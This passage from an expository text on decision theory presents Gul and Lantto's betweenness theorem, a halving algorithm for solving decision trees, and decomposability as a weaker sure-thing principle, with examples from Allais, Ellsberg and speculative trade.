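The last condition comes from research on whether people's utility functions are stable. The economist Harry Markowitz had suggested that a person's utility curve has an inflection point at the level of wealth they are used to. If an agent ranks lotteries over final wealth, its customary wealth cannot matter in itself, but its wealth can affect which lotteries are available to it. Gul and Lantto therefore define a *status quo dependent expected utility maximiser*, whose utility function can differ from tree to tree. Its optimal plans in each tree are those with the highest expected utility according to that tree's function.

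### The theorem and its proof

For any agent whose behaviour is consistent with a continuous, monotone ranking of lotteries, the following are equivalent:

- The agent satisfies weak consequentialism.
- The agent satisfies dynamic programming solvability.
- The agent maximises expected utility, with a utility function that may vary from tree to tree.
- The agent's ranking satisfies betweenness.

To derive betweenness from solvability, we need to show that every mixture of two equally good lotteries X and Y is exactly as good as they are.

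Suppose some mixture were better than X and Y. By continuity, one of the mixtures is best. We can write it as M = pX + (1−p)Y with p no greater than 1/2, swapping the names X and Y if necessary. We now build a tree with three branches. Branches 1 and 2 have probability p each and lead to a choice between X and Y. Branch 3 has the remaining probability, 1−2p, and leads to Y. One plan chooses X on branch 1 and Y on branch 2, and another chooses Y on branch 1 and X on branch 2. Both give X with probability p and Y otherwise, so both yield M. Every plan in this tree yields some mixture of X and Y, and none of these is better than M, so both plans are optimal. By solvability, we can take Y on branch 1 from one plan and Y on branch 2 from the other, and the result must also be optimal. But that plan yields Y for certain, and M is better than Y, which is a contradiction. So no mixture is better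 than X and Y.

To show that no mixture is worse, we use a tree with two branches, which have probabilities p and 1−p for any p and each lead to a choice between X and Y. Choosing X on both branches yields X, and choosing Y on both yields Y. Both plans are optimal because the other plans yield mixtures, which we have already shown are no better. By solvability, choosing X on the first branch and Y on the second is also optimal. That plan yields pX + (1−p)Y, so the mixture is as good as X and Y.

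The converse uses the local utility function u(x, v*), where v* is the value of the best plan in a tree. As with any single menu of lotteries, the agent chooses like an expected utility maximiser with this function. The optimal plans have an expected utility of exactly v*, and all others have less. This also establishes the condition about utility that varies from tree to tree. Suppose two optimal plans share the same initial choice, but the commuter drives in the rain under the first and takes the bus under the second. Each plan's expected utility is a sum with one term per branch. If the first plan had a larger term on the rain branch, replacing the bus with the car would raise the second plan's total above v*, which is impossible. The two plans must therefore have equal terms on every branch, so any combination of them also adds up to v* and is optimal.

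The proof that weak consequentialism implies betweenness uses an agent that has to toss again, much as Benjamin asks his mother to do. Suppose, as before, that M = pX + (1−p)Y is a best mixture and better than X and Y, and that no equally good mixture contains less X. The agent can take X outright, or accept a gamble that gives it Y with probability 1−p and otherwise a choice between X and M. If it gambles and then chooses X, it gets M overall, the best lottery available. But M is also on offer at the later node, so by weak consequentialism the agent may choose M there. It then gets X with probability p². This mixture has to be as good as M but contains less X, which contradicts the assumption that no equally good mixture does.

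The theorem concerns agents that can rank all lotteries. In *Dynamic Programming and Subtree Perfectness for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Rewards*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) give a sufficient condition for dynamic programming to work in their setting with arbitrary choice functions, which select acceptable options from a menu and need not come from a ranking.

### The same node in different trees

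An agent that satisfies solvability can treat the branches of a tree separately, but it may choose differently at the same branch in another tree. The earlier disappointment-averse agent, with β = 1 and utilities of 0, 0.87 and 1 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, is an example. In each of two trees, it has a 0.11 probability of reaching a choice between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. In the first tree it otherwise gets nothing, and its best plan is to take the risk, because it prefers gamble 4 to gamble 3. In the second it otherwise gets $1 million, and its best plan is to take the certain million, because it prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2. The agent satisfies solvability in both trees but violates consequentialism, because it chooses differently at identical nodes.

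Ordinary backward induction cannot reproduce this behaviour. Siniscalchi explains that the method usually works because an agent ranks its options at a node the same way it ranks the same courses of action from any earlier point. If our agent applies one fixed utility function at the node, or replaces the risky option with its certainty equivalent, it must make the same choice in both trees, and that choice is wrong in one of them. LaValle and Wapman had argued that rolling back requires independence. Gul and Lantto reply that this is true only if the rule for rolling back must be the same in every tree, which amounts to assuming consequentialism again. Sarin and Wakker also replace options with certainty equivalents, so their framework leaves less room for betweenness theories than Gul and Lantto's does.

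Even within one tree, solvability concerns only combinations of optimal plans, so a suboptimal plan for one branch can change what is best on another. Suppose tickets 12 to 100 also lead to a choice, between $1 million and nothing. The tree's four plans then yield Allais's four gambles, and the best plan is to take the million at both nodes. But if the agent planned to take nothing on tickets 12 to 100, it would do better to take the risk on tickets 1 to 11.

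### The halving algorithm

To solve the tree, the agent needs the local utility function for v*, but v* is the value of the plan it is looking for. Gul and Lantto get round this by guessing a value and improving the guess. They describe the method for a list of lotteries and measure value by certainty equivalents in money, which requires a somewhat stronger form of continuity. At the start, the certainty equivalents may lie anywhere between the worst and the best sum. Each round has three steps:

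1. Take the midpoint of the range as the guess.
2. Using the local utility function for that guess, compare the expected utility of each remaining lottery with the utility of getting the guessed sum for certain.
3. If any lotteries do at least as well as the sure sum, keep those and the upper half of the range. If none does, keep them all and the lower half.

Under this function, a lottery's expected utility is at least the utility of the sure sum exactly when the agent finds the lottery at least as good as the sum. The best lottery therefore survives every round, and its certainty equivalent stays within the range. With n lotteries, each round takes at most n calculations of expected utility. After k rounds, the certainty equivalents of the remaining lotteries differ from that of the best one by at most 1/2ᵏ of the original range. If that range is 0 to 100, the difference after ten rounds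 is at most 100/1,024, or about 0.1.

As an example, take an agent with β = 1 whose utility equals money, so that under the guess v it counts any sum x above v as (x + v)/2. It can have $40 for certain, an even chance of $100 or nothing, or a 0.8 chance of $62 and otherwise nothing. The middle columns show the expected utilities:

| Guess | $40 for certain | 0.5 chance of $100 | 0.8 chance of $62 | Result |
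|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40.0 | 37.5 | 44.8 | None reaches 50; the range becomes 0 to 50 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 31.3 | 34.8 | All reach 25; the range becomes 25 to 50 |
| 37.5 | 38.8 | 34.4 | 39.8 | The chance of $100 drops out; the range becomes 37.5 to 50 |
| 43.75 | 40.0 | – | 42.3 | Neither reaches 43.75; the range becomes 37.5 to 43.75 |
| 40.625 | 40.0 | – | 41.1 | The certain $40 drops out |

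After five rounds, only the 0.8 chance of $62 is left. Its exact value is 49.6/1.2, or about 41.3. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would have picked the even chance of $100, which has the highest average.

An agent that stops at a bad guess can choose wrongly, just as it can with Allais's gambles if it keeps using one local utility function. Gul and Lantto suggest that such errors might explain some of the intransitive choices and preference reversals people make in experiments. On this account, people with consistent preferences sometimes compare two options using an unsuitable utility function.

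### Searching a whole tree

A large tree has too many plans to list, but the same search still works because the agent can find the best plan for any guess by ordinary backward induction.

For a given guess v, a plan's expected utility under u(x, v) is at least v exactly when the plan's value is at least v. Some plan in the tree is therefore worth at least v exactly when the highest expected utility under u(x, v) is at least v. To find this maximum, the agent rolls back the tree using u(x, v) throughout, averaging at chance nodes and taking the best option at choice nodes. If the maximum is at least v, the best plan's value lies in the upper half of the range. Otherwise, it lies in the lower half.

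The table shows five rounds for the tree in which tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, with values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Guess | $1 million for certain | 10/11 chance of $5 million | Best plan's expected utility | Range after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.682 | 0.075 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.063 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.498 | 0.511 | 0.056 | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.053 | 0 to 0.0625 |
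| 0.03125 | 0.451 | 0.469 | 0.052 | 0.03125 to 0.0625 |

At the initial guess, the million looks slightly better, but at every lower guess, taking the risk looks better. The search converges to 0.0526, the value of gamble 4. If tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million instead, the initial guess gives an expected utility of 0.685. This is above 0.5, so the search moves to higher guesses, and the agent keeps choosing the million as the search approaches 0.87.

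The agent can stop whenever the range is narrow enough and follow the plan it found at the last guess that passed. That plan is worth at least the bottom of the range, and no plan is worth more than the top. With twenty pieces of news and two options for each, ten rounds require 200 choices, ten times as many as an expected utility maximiser needs. With the direct formula of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the agent doesn't have to solve an implicit equation for each lottery, but it would still have to apply the formula to one plan after another.

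The search also helps Machina's agent, which has to remember the risks it has borne. If its preferences satisfy betweenness, it can summarise those risks in a single number, v*, and judge its options at every later node by u(x, v*). It still has to decide where the tree begins, since v* depends on that, and it has to search again if an opportunity comes up that was not in the tree.

### Should ease of solution count?

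Gul and Lantto conclude that their analysis strongly supports betweenness. They regard the experimental evidence on the axiom as inconclusive and doubt that any theory of rational behaviour would fit everything people do. They prefer to ask what a theory of choice needs to work in a typical application, and to build that into the theory. They argue that the agent's preferences must satisfy betweenness if the theory is to extend sensibly to decision trees.

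But it is odd to criticise someone's preferences because they make problems hard to solve. A chess player who cannot find the best move has no reason to stop wanting to win. An agent that likes mixtures for their own sake might respond to a difficult tree by thinking longer or settling for a good enough plan. One can reply that a theory no one can follow gives no guidance. Gul and Lantto acknowledge that most people do not maximise an arbitrarily complicated utility function, and that a normative theory may serve at best as a standard for judging behaviour. The difficulty of following a theory is a good reason to look for approximate methods such as theirs, but a weaker reason to rule out preferences in advance.

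The argument from ease can also count against expected utility. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, studies agents who face many related decisions at once, such as an investor with dozens of assets. A way of choosing is *tractable* if a computer can carry it out in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. Maximising expected utility is intractable for many utility functions, assuming standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP. If the investor cares only about total income, for example, she can maximise expected utility tractably only if she is risk neutral. For many objectives, no tractable rule that satisfies the expected utility axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable payoff, however small. Some tractable rules that violate the axioms can guarantee a substantial fraction, such as half.

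Solvability does not ensure that an agent can find its best plan in a reasonable time. Every expected utility maximiser satisfies betweenness and therefore solvability, which removes the difficulty of coordinating choices across branches, but Camara's investor may still have too many combinations to consider on a single branch. In a later article, Camara calls it almost tautological that real choices must be tractable, but thinks it less obvious that tractability should be a central concern in the study of human behaviour. An agent also doesn't need solvability in every tree to plan easily. The firm in Sarin and Wakker's example can roll back its tree with rank-dependent utility, which violates betweenness, if it gives up the reduction principle.

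Weak consequentialism gives a better reason to accept betweenness, because it does not depend on how hard a problem is to solve. Someone who prefers a particular mixture to both of its parts must at some node turn down the lottery they liked best at the start, although it is still available and they have gained no new options. The mother can say that a second toss would be unfair to Abigail, but a person gambling only with their own money needs a different explanation. They might say that they care about the overall spread of their chances, including those that have already passed, and that tossing again would change it. This is Machina's defence of borne risks, applied to a case in which the agent has lost nothing by bearing the risk.

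## Decomposability as a weaker sure-thing principle (1997–2000)

Gul and Lantto's theorem is about lotteries with given probabilities, but Savage's businessman has only his own beliefs about the election. In *Weakening the Sure-Thing Principle*, Grant, Kajii and Polak (1997) looked for a condition on acts that would support his reasoning without the rest of P2. They first called this condition the weak sure-thing principle, then weak decomposability in the version published in 2000. It is now usually called *decomposability*.

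### The axiom

For all acts a and b and every event R:

- if a ≽ (b on R, a elsewhere)
- and a ≽ (a on R, b elsewhere),
- then a ≽ b.

Suppose the businessman is inclined to buy, and that he prefers neither backing out only if the Republican wins nor backing out only if the Democrat wins to buying whoever wins. Then, by decomposability, he does not prefer to back out altogether. Equivalently, if b is better than a, then at least one of the two partial changes from a to b is already an improvement.

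The dominance form of P2, which Baccelli and Hartmann call D2, has the same conclusion as decomposability. D2 lets us compare a and b on R with any third act c held fixed outside R, and then compare them outside R with c held fixed on R. If we set c equal to a, these become the two comparisons used in decomposability. The businessman then never has to consider the proceeds of an unrelated venture, because he compares only the four plans he already has.

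P2 implies decomposability because decomposability is a special case of D2, which is equivalent to P2. Grant, Roorda and Yang also prove this directly. Suppose a passes both tests in the axiom. In the first, P2 lets us replace a with b outside R in both acts, which gives (a on R, b elsewhere) ≽ b. The second test and transitivity then give a ≽ b.

The axiom is stated for two events, but it extends to any finite number. Suppose an Independent is also running and, for each of the three candidates, the businessman would not prefer backing out only if that candidate wins to always buying. By decomposability, he would not prefer backing out if either the Republican or the Independent wins. We can then treat "the Republican or the Independent wins" as one event and "the Democrat wins" as the other. Backing out on either event alone is no improvement, so backing out whoever wins is no improvement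 either. A fourth candidate would require one more application of the axiom.

One can also start from the opposite plan. A businessman who is inclined not to buy might find that buying only under a Republican would be better, and that buying only under a Democrat would be better too. He should then prefer buying under both to not buying. This is the strict form of the axiom:

if (a on R, b elsewhere) ≻ b and (b on R, a elsewhere) ≻ b, then a ≻ b.

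Halevy (2004) uses this form in *The possibility of speculative trade between dynamically consistent agents*. Grant, Kajii and Polak also stated their axiom with strict preferences and proved it equivalent to several versions with weak preferences.

### The wind farm and the reactor

Decomposability does not imply P2. Grant, Roorda and Yang show this with an investor, Denise Makim, who can put her money into a wind farm or a small nuclear reactor and need not decide until she knows who has won the election. She ranks her four plans as follows, from best to worst:

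1. the wind farm whoever wins
2. the reactor if the Republican wins, and otherwise the wind farm
3. the reactor whoever wins
4. the wind farm if the Republican wins, and otherwise the reactor

Plans 1 and 2 both give her the wind farm under a Democrat, and she prefers the one that also gives her the wind farm under a Republican. Plans 3 and 4 both give her the reactor under a Democrat, and she prefers the one that also gives her the reactor under a Republican. Her ranking of the two projects in the Republican case therefore depends on what she would get in the Democratic case, which violates P2.

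Her ranking would violate decomposability if she preferred one plan to another even though neither half of the change was an improvement on its own. Only two changes, from plan 3 to plan 1 and from plan 4 to plan 2, alter both cases and lead to a better plan. In the first, switching to the wind farm only if a Democrat wins gives plan 2, which she prefers to plan 3. In the second, switching to the reactor only if a Republican wins gives plan 3, which she prefers to plan 4. So her ranking is consistent with decomposability.

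Grant, Roorda and Yang construct a complete ranking of acts that contains this ranking of the four plans and still satisfies the axiom. Makim thinks the Republican has a 0.11 chance of winning. The wind farm earns $1 billion whoever wins. If the Republican wins, the reactor has a 10/11 chance of earning $5 billion and otherwise earns nothing. If the Democrat wins, it earns either $5 billion or nothing, and she cannot say how likely either result is. Being as cautious as possible, she treats that prospect as no better than earning nothing.

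Her plans, in the order of her ranking, then amount to Allais's gambles 1, 2, 4 and 3, with billions in place of millions. If she is also disappointment averse, with parameter β and utilities of 0 for nothing and 1 for $5 billion, she ranks the plans in this order whenever the utility of $1 billion lies between

10/(11 + β) and (100 + 89β)/(110 + 99β).

For β = 1, these limits are about 0.833 and 0.904, so the value of 0.87 that produced Allais's choices earlier falls between them. An agent can therefore both make Allais's choices and satisfy decomposability.

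Makim cannot say which project she would want if the Republican won until she knows what she would have had under the Democrat. Savage adopted P2 because he needed a single answer to define preference given an event. Grant, Roorda and Yang interpret "a is at least as good as b given R" as the comparison of a with (b on R, a elsewhere), so the judgement is always relative to what a gives outside R. Anyone who accepts consequentialism, the view that learning of a Republican win makes the Democratic case irrelevant, will find this interpretation too weak. The businessman's reasoning does not settle whether consequentialism is right. He buys because neither election result gives him a reason to back out, and decomposability is enough for that inference.

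### An agent that violates it

An agent that follows rank-dependent utility can fail the test. Suppose its utility equals money in millions of dollars. It values a lottery by multiplying each increase from one prize to the next by the square of the chance of winning at least the higher prize, then adding the results. A coin will be tossed, and for each of heads and tails, the agent can choose either $0.80 million for certain or a 90% chance of $1 million.

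If it takes the sure amount on both sides, the plan is worth 0.80. If it gambles on both sides, it has a 0.9 chance of 1, worth 0.9² = 0.81. If it takes the sure amount on one side and gambles on the other, it has a 0.95 chance of at least 0.80 and a 0.45 chance of 1, so the plan is worth

0.80 × 0.95² + 0.20 × 0.45² = 0.722 + 0.0405 = 0.7625.

Starting from the sure amount on both sides, the agent gains nothing by gambling on heads alone or on tails alone. Yet it would gain by gambling on both. A disappointment-averse agent with β = 1 and the same utilities has no such trouble:

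| Plan | Rank-dependent value | Disappointment-averse value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for certain on both sides | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One of each | 0.7625 | 0.806 |
| 90% chance of 1 on both sides | 0.81 | 0.818 |

Each switch adds a 0.05 chance of getting nothing, which lowers the value for the rank-dependent agent by about the same amount, 0.078 for the first switch and 0.074 for the second. The gains differ much more. The first switch creates a 0.45 chance of the extra 0.20, which adds only 0.0405 because the agent squares the probability. The second doubles that chance, which quadruples its square and adds another 0.1215.

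The agent makes no mistake if it values all four plans as wholes, since it then finds that gambling on both sides is best. But it can go wrong if it reasons case by case. If its provisional plan is to take the sure amount on both sides, it can check each side and find no reason to change. The same is true if it starts with the plan to gamble on both sides. The same reasoning therefore supports both plans, although the agent ranks one above the other. Decomposability rules this out, because if a passes the tests against b, and b passes them against a, then a ≽ b and b ≽ a, so the agent ranks neither above the other.

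### Why betweenness is the same condition

The plan with one of each is a mixture of the other two, and the rank-dependent agent ranks it below both, so the agent also violates betweenness. Grant, Kajii and Polak prove that a probabilistically sophisticated agent's preferences over acts satisfy decomposability if and only if its underlying preferences over lotteries satisfy betweenness.

One direction follows quickly from Dekel's local utility function. Let v be the value of act a. Under u(x, v), the expected utility of a is v, and another act is no better than a if and only if its expected utility is at most v. The expected utility of a is the sum A₁ + A₂ = v, where A₁ comes from event R and A₂ comes from the other states. B₁ and B₂ are the corresponding parts for b.

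If a ≽ (b on R, a elsewhere), then B₁ + A₂ ≤ v = A₁ + A₂, so B₁ ≤ A₁. If a ≽ (a on R, b elsewhere), then A₁ + B₂ ≤ v, so B₂ ≤ A₂. Adding these inequalities gives B₁ + B₂ ≤ v. B₁ + B₂ is the expected utility of b under u(x, v), so a ≽ b, as decomposability requires.

The other direction requires showing that an agent that violates betweenness also violates decomposability somewhere. The coin example shows this for an agent that ranks a mixture below both of its parts. For an agent that ranks a mixture above both parts, we can use a variant of the example of the mother with one treat. Suppose she draws one of ten tickets instead of tossing a coin, and likes a plan better the closer it comes to giving each child an even chance. Her current plan gives Abigail the treat on tickets 1 to 3, and the alternative gives it to Abigail on tickets 4 to 8. Under each plan, Benjamin gets the treat on the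 remaining tickets.

| Plan | Abigail's chance |
|---|---|
| Current plan | 0.3 |
| Alternative on tickets 1–3 only | 0 |
| Alternative on tickets 4–10 only | 0.8 |
| Alternative on all tickets | 0.5 |

Each half of the change moves Abigail's chance further from 0.5, so the mother rejects both halves. She would still welcome the whole change.

Because of the equivalence, the laboratory evidence against betweenness also counts against decomposability, at least for people whose choices depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes. Decomposability is better supported as a norm than as a description of how people choose.

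### Without probabilities

The short proof above never uses the agent's probabilities by themselves. It needs only a total with one part for each event, where each part may depend on the value of the act as a whole. The same argument therefore works for an agent whose value v for an act with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ on n events solves

φ₁(x₁, v) + … + φₙ(xₙ, v) = 0,

provided that the left side always falls as v rises. This is an *implicit additive representation*. It is additive because each event contributes one term, and implicit because the value appears inside the terms. Grant, Kajii and Polak prove the harder converse, that decomposability implies a representation of this kind even if the agent is not probabilistically sophisticated.

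The table sets the three formulas side by side:

| Preferences | Condition on the value v |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) = v |
| Decomposability with probabilistic beliefs | p₁u(x₁, v) + … + pₙu(xₙ, v) = v |
| Decomposability alone | φ₁(x₁, v) + … + φₙ(xₙ, v) = 0 |

The last row does not separate how likely an event is from how much the agent cares about what happens on it. To reach expected utility, one must split each term into a probability and a utility, then show that the utility does not vary with v. P2 helps with both steps in Savage's theorem, so replacing it with decomposability removes that help from both. Grant, Kajii and Polak could therefore describe their axiom as part of a foundation for "subjective betweenness theory", in which the agent's own beliefs replace given probabilities, but they need another assumption to establish that the agent's probabilities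 exist.

### Ellsberg's choices again

Grant, Kajii and Polak also report that decomposability is consistent with the Ellsberg paradox. An invented agent can illustrate this for the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Let winning $100 have a utility of 1 and winning nothing a utility of 0. The agent weights each colour, but its weights depend on the value v of the bet: 1/2 − v/3 for red, and 1/4 + v/6 each for black and yellow. The weights always add up to 1. For bet 1, which wins on red, the value solves v = 1/2 − v/3, so v = 0.375. The others work the same way:

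| Bet | Wins on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 0.375 |
| 2 | Black | 0.300 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | 0.643 |
| 4 | Black or yellow | 0.750 |

The agent prefers bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, which are Ellsberg's choices. It satisfies decomposability for every event because it values bets using an implicit additive formula.

However, the agent makes these choices because it gives red more weight than black when it judges a poor bet and less when it judges a good one, even though it knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Any agent with an implicit additive formula has to shift its weights in this way to make Ellsberg's choices. Most people who make those choices would instead say that they prefer known chances to unknown ones.

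That preference often conflicts with decomposability. For example, a bettor who judges each ticket by the worst possible mix of black and yellow balls sees no value in a ticket that wins only on black, since there may be no black balls, or in one that wins only on yellow, since there may be no yellow balls. But she values a ticket that wins on either colour as a 2/3 chance of $100. If she starts with no ticket, she wants the combined change even though neither part appeals to her alone, which violates the axiom.

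Ellsberg's other well-known problem uses two urns. *Trade Between Rational Agents as a Result of Asymmetric Information* (Halevy, 1998) uses it to show how a preference for known chances clashes with the sure-thing principle. The first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball from each. Many people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but would rather bet on the first urn.

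Suppose such a person holds a bet that pays $100 if the first ball is red, and can exchange it for one that pays $101 if the first ball is black. They prefer the second bet because it pays a dollar more. Now let R be the event that the two balls have the same colour. If the person makes the exchange only on R, they win if both balls are black, or if the first is red and the second black, which means they win exactly when the second ball is black. If they make the exchange only when the colours differ, they win exactly when the second ball is red. Either way, they would be replacing a bet on the known urn with a bet on the unknown one, and an extra dollar does not make up for that. They therefore reject the exchange on R and reject it when the colours differ, but accept it unconditionally, which violates decomposability.

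The axiom is therefore compatible with Ellsberg's one-urn choices but not his two-urn choices. Halevy makes the related point that the implicit additive representation covers some, but not all, preferences that are averse to unknown chances. Grant, Roorda and Yang leave more room for caution by applying the axiom only to events that the agent can learn about before choosing. In their main examples, the agent has a precise probability for each of these events and may be vague about everything else. The cautious bettor satisfies this version if she can learn only whether the ball is red. She adds a third of the utility she gets on red to two thirds of the worst utility she might get otherwise, and a sum with one term for red and one for not red satisfies the axiom. Makim can likewise reason soundly about the election without knowing what would happen with the reactor under a Democrat.

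The narrower version is easier to accept, but an agent that satisfies it can treat branches separately only when it has clear probabilities for them. Whether that is enough depends on how often the agent must plan for news whose likelihood it cannot judge.

### Solvability and games

Dynamic programming solvability, like decomposability, is about combining judgements on separate branches, but it applies only to plans that are already optimal. Grant, Kajii and Polak describe the two as "almost equivalent". Gul and Lantto's commuter example shows how close they are.

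The commuter's two optimal plans are drive-or-cycle and bus-or-walk, with the choice for rain named first. Suppose both combinations of these plans, drive-or-walk and bus-or-cycle, were worse. Starting from drive-or-walk, switching to the bus in the rain gives an optimal plan (bus-or-walk), and so does switching to cycling in the sun (drive-or-cycle). Each change alone is an improvement, so by the strict form of decomposability the commuter must prefer making both, which gives bus-or-cycle, to drive-or-walk. But the same argument starting from bus-or-cycle shows that they must have the opposite preference, which is a contradiction. So at least one of the combinations is also optimal.

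Solvability requires both to be optimal. A commuter who ranks three of the four plans equal first and the fourth below them violates solvability but not decomposability. For preferences over all lotteries, the two conditions are equivalent, because each is equivalent to betweenness.

Grant, Kajii and Polak also apply decomposability to games of incomplete information, in which each player learns something private before acting, such as how much an item at auction is worth to them. A player's strategy specifies one action for each thing they might learn.

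Game theorists often use the *agent-normal form* of a game, which replaces each player with a team that has one member for each thing the player might learn. All the members share the player's preferences, but each chooses only one action. Any Nash equilibrium among the original players is also one among the team members, because a member who changes action changes only part of the player's strategy. The converse can fail. Suppose a player with the rank-dependent preferences above learns how the coin has landed before choosing, and the members who act on heads and tails both take the sure 0.80. The team is in equilibrium, because a change by either member alone would lower the value to 0.7625. But the player would rather change both actions, which would raise the value to 0.81.

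If the player's preferences satisfy decomposability, the team cannot get stuck in this way. When no member can improve matters alone, the members cannot improve them together either, however many members there are. Grant, Kajii and Polak conclude that players can leave each action to the member who has the relevant information, as expected utility maximisers can, and that this result does not require players' beliefs to be probabilities.

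## When planning branch by branch finds the best plan (2004–2024)

Decomposability stops a team from getting stuck when each member can change only one action. A single agent can get stuck in the same way if it makes a plan and then reconsiders it one branch at a time. Grant, Roorda and Yang proved in 2022 that if the agent's preferences satisfy decomposability, a plan it does not want to change on any single branch is the best plan in the tree. They also proved that if its preferences violate the axiom, there is a tree in which the agent does not want to change its plan on any single branch, even though a better plan is available.

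### Consistent and optimal plans

In their trees, the agent learns the value of a signal and then picks an act from a fixed menu. Denise Makim's menu consists of the wind farm and the reactor, and her signal is the election result. A plan assigns an act from the menu to each value of the signal, and it is *optimal* if the agent, before learning that value, finds it at least as good as every other plan in the tree.

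Whether the agent wants to change its plan later depends on its preferences after the signal. Under *resolute conditioning*, these preferences depend on the plan. Suppose the agent has adopted plan a and learns that event R has occurred. It then finds act c at least as good as act d exactly when

(c on R, a elsewhere) ≽ (d on R, a elsewhere).

The agent judges its options on R as it would have judged them at the start, holding the rest of its plan fixed. A plan is *consistent* if, after every signal, the agent finds its planned act at least as good as any other act on the menu.

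Under resolute conditioning, every optimal plan is consistent, because changing it on one branch gives another plan in the same tree, and no plan in that tree is better. A consistent plan may not be optimal, because several changes together can improve a plan that no single change improves. The theorem states that, under resolute conditioning, every consistent plan is optimal if and only if the agent's preferences over acts satisfy decomposability.

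To see why the axiom is necessary, suppose the agent violates it. Then there are acts a and b and an event R such that

- a ≽ (b on R, a elsewhere)
- and a ≽ (a on R, b elsewhere),
- but b ≻ a.

The agent chooses between a and b after a signal reveals only whether R occurred. The plan to take a in both cases is consistent, because switching to b in either case alone does not improve it. But taking b in both cases is better, so the plan is not optimal.

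To see why the axiom is sufficient, take a consistent plan a and any other plan b in a tree whose signals correspond to the events R₁, …, Rₙ. Consistency implies that a ≽ (b on Rᵢ, a elsewhere) for each i. We need to derive a ≽ b from these n comparisons. In the election with three candidates, two applications of the axiom were enough, and the general proof repeats the same step.

Let bₖ be the plan that follows b on the first k events and a on the rest. We already know that a ≽ b₁. Suppose we have shown that a ≽ bₖ. The next plan, bₖ₊₁, differs from a on one more event, Rₖ₊₁. If we change a only on Rₖ₊₁, the result is no better than a, because a is consistent. If we make only the earlier changes, the result is bₖ, which is also no better than a. These are the two tests in decomposability, so a ≽ bₖ₊₁. After n steps we reach b, so a ≽ b.

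The theorem does not help an agent that judges each branch only by what it can still win. The disappointment-averse agent satisfies decomposability, but if it judges branches this way, it abandons the risky plan for the certain million. The result therefore matters most to someone who already accepts resolute choice, which Hammond and others reject.

### Improving a plan one signal at a time

The theorem also suggests a way to find the best plan. Grant, Roorda and Yang describe a version of *coordinate ascent*, a method that operations researchers and computer scientists use to maximise a function by adjusting one variable at a time:

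1. Start with the plan that takes the first act on the menu after every signal.
2. Go through the signals in order. For each signal, try every act on the menu while holding the rest of the current plan fixed, and switch whenever the result is better.
3. If a full sweep through the signals changes nothing, stop. Otherwise, sweep again.

The procedure must stop, because each switch leads to a strictly better plan and the tree has finitely many plans. It can stop only at a consistent plan, which is optimal if the agent's preferences satisfy decomposability. If they don't, the procedure can stop before it reaches an optimal plan, as it would for the rank-dependent agent with the coin if that agent started with the sure $0.80 million on both sides.

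Makim, whose preferences violate P2 but satisfy decomposability, likes the wind farm whoever wins best of her four plans. Suppose she starts with her third choice, the reactor whoever wins:

| Sweep | Signal | Change she considers | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican | Reactor to wind farm | Rejects it, since it leads from her third plan to her last |
| 1 | Democrat | Reactor to wind farm | Makes it, moving from her third plan to her second |
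| 2 | Republican | Reactor to wind farm | Makes it, moving from her second plan to her first |
| 2 | Democrat | Wind farm to reactor | Rejects it, since it leads from her first plan to her last |
| 3 | Both | Wind farm to reactor | Rejects both changes and stops |

Makim rejects the wind farm under a Republican in the first sweep but accepts it in the second, because her plan for a Democrat has changed in between. An agent that satisfies P2 never has to revisit a signal, because its first sweep finds the best plan.

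Decomposability also makes it easier to check a plan that someone else proposes. With k acts and n signals there are kⁿ plans, so a full check requires kⁿ − 1 comparisons. Under decomposability, the agent needs to compare the proposal only with the (k − 1)n plans that differ from it after exactly one signal. With 3 acts and 10 signals, that is 20 comparisons instead of 59,048.

Finding a plan can take longer than checking one. Each sweep takes little computation, but Grant, Roorda and Yang prove only that the procedure ends, and they give no bound on the number of sweeps below the number of plans. Gul and Lantto's halving search needs a predictable number of rounds, but the agent must know its local utility function. Coordinate ascent requires only that the agent can compare two whole plans, and it works even if the agent has no probabilities.

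### Trade between people with different information

Halevy had found a similar role for decomposability in 2004, in a problem about trade. Suppose two people share a risk under a contract, and no other contract would be better for both. One of them then receives private information. If it is now common knowledge between them that both want to exchange the contract for another, economists call this *speculative trade*. "No-trade" theorems rule it out for people who maximise expected utility.

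Earlier work had shown that speculative trade becomes possible if people depart from expected utility but keep consequentialism. This is perhaps unsurprising, since such people change their minds about their own plans. Halevy asked whether speculative trade is also possible with resolute people, whose later preferences agree with their earlier ones.

His example involves Alice, who will learn which of two states is true, and Bob, who will not. To make it concrete, let the states be rain and dry weather, and suppose the contract can have old or new terms for each:

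| Terms if it rains | Terms if it is dry | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Third | Second |
| New | Old | Joint first | Joint last |
| Old | New | Joint first | Joint last |
| New | New | Last | First |

Alice and Bob begin with the old terms for both kinds of weather. Every contract that Alice prefers to this one is worse for Bob, and the only contract that Bob prefers is worse for Alice.

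Suppose Alice learns that it is raining. Being resolute, she compares the new terms for rain with the old ones while holding the old terms for dry weather fixed. She is comparing the second row with the first, so she prefers the new terms. If it is dry, she reasons the same way, so in either case she is willing to replace the old contract with the new one. Bob has learned nothing and likes the new contract best, so he agrees. Alice ends up with the contract she ranked last, and both could have predicted this before the weather was known. If Bob had learned the weather too, he would have refused, because he dislikes changing the terms for only one kind of weather.

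Alice and Bob both violate decomposability. Alice likes each half of the change but not the whole, while Bob likes the whole but neither half. The trade requires both violations. If Alice satisfied the axiom and liked each half, she would also like the whole change. Bob likes it too, so they could have improved the old contract at the start. If Bob satisfied the axiom and liked the whole change, he would like at least one half. Alice likes both halves, so they could have improved the old contract by making just that half of the change.

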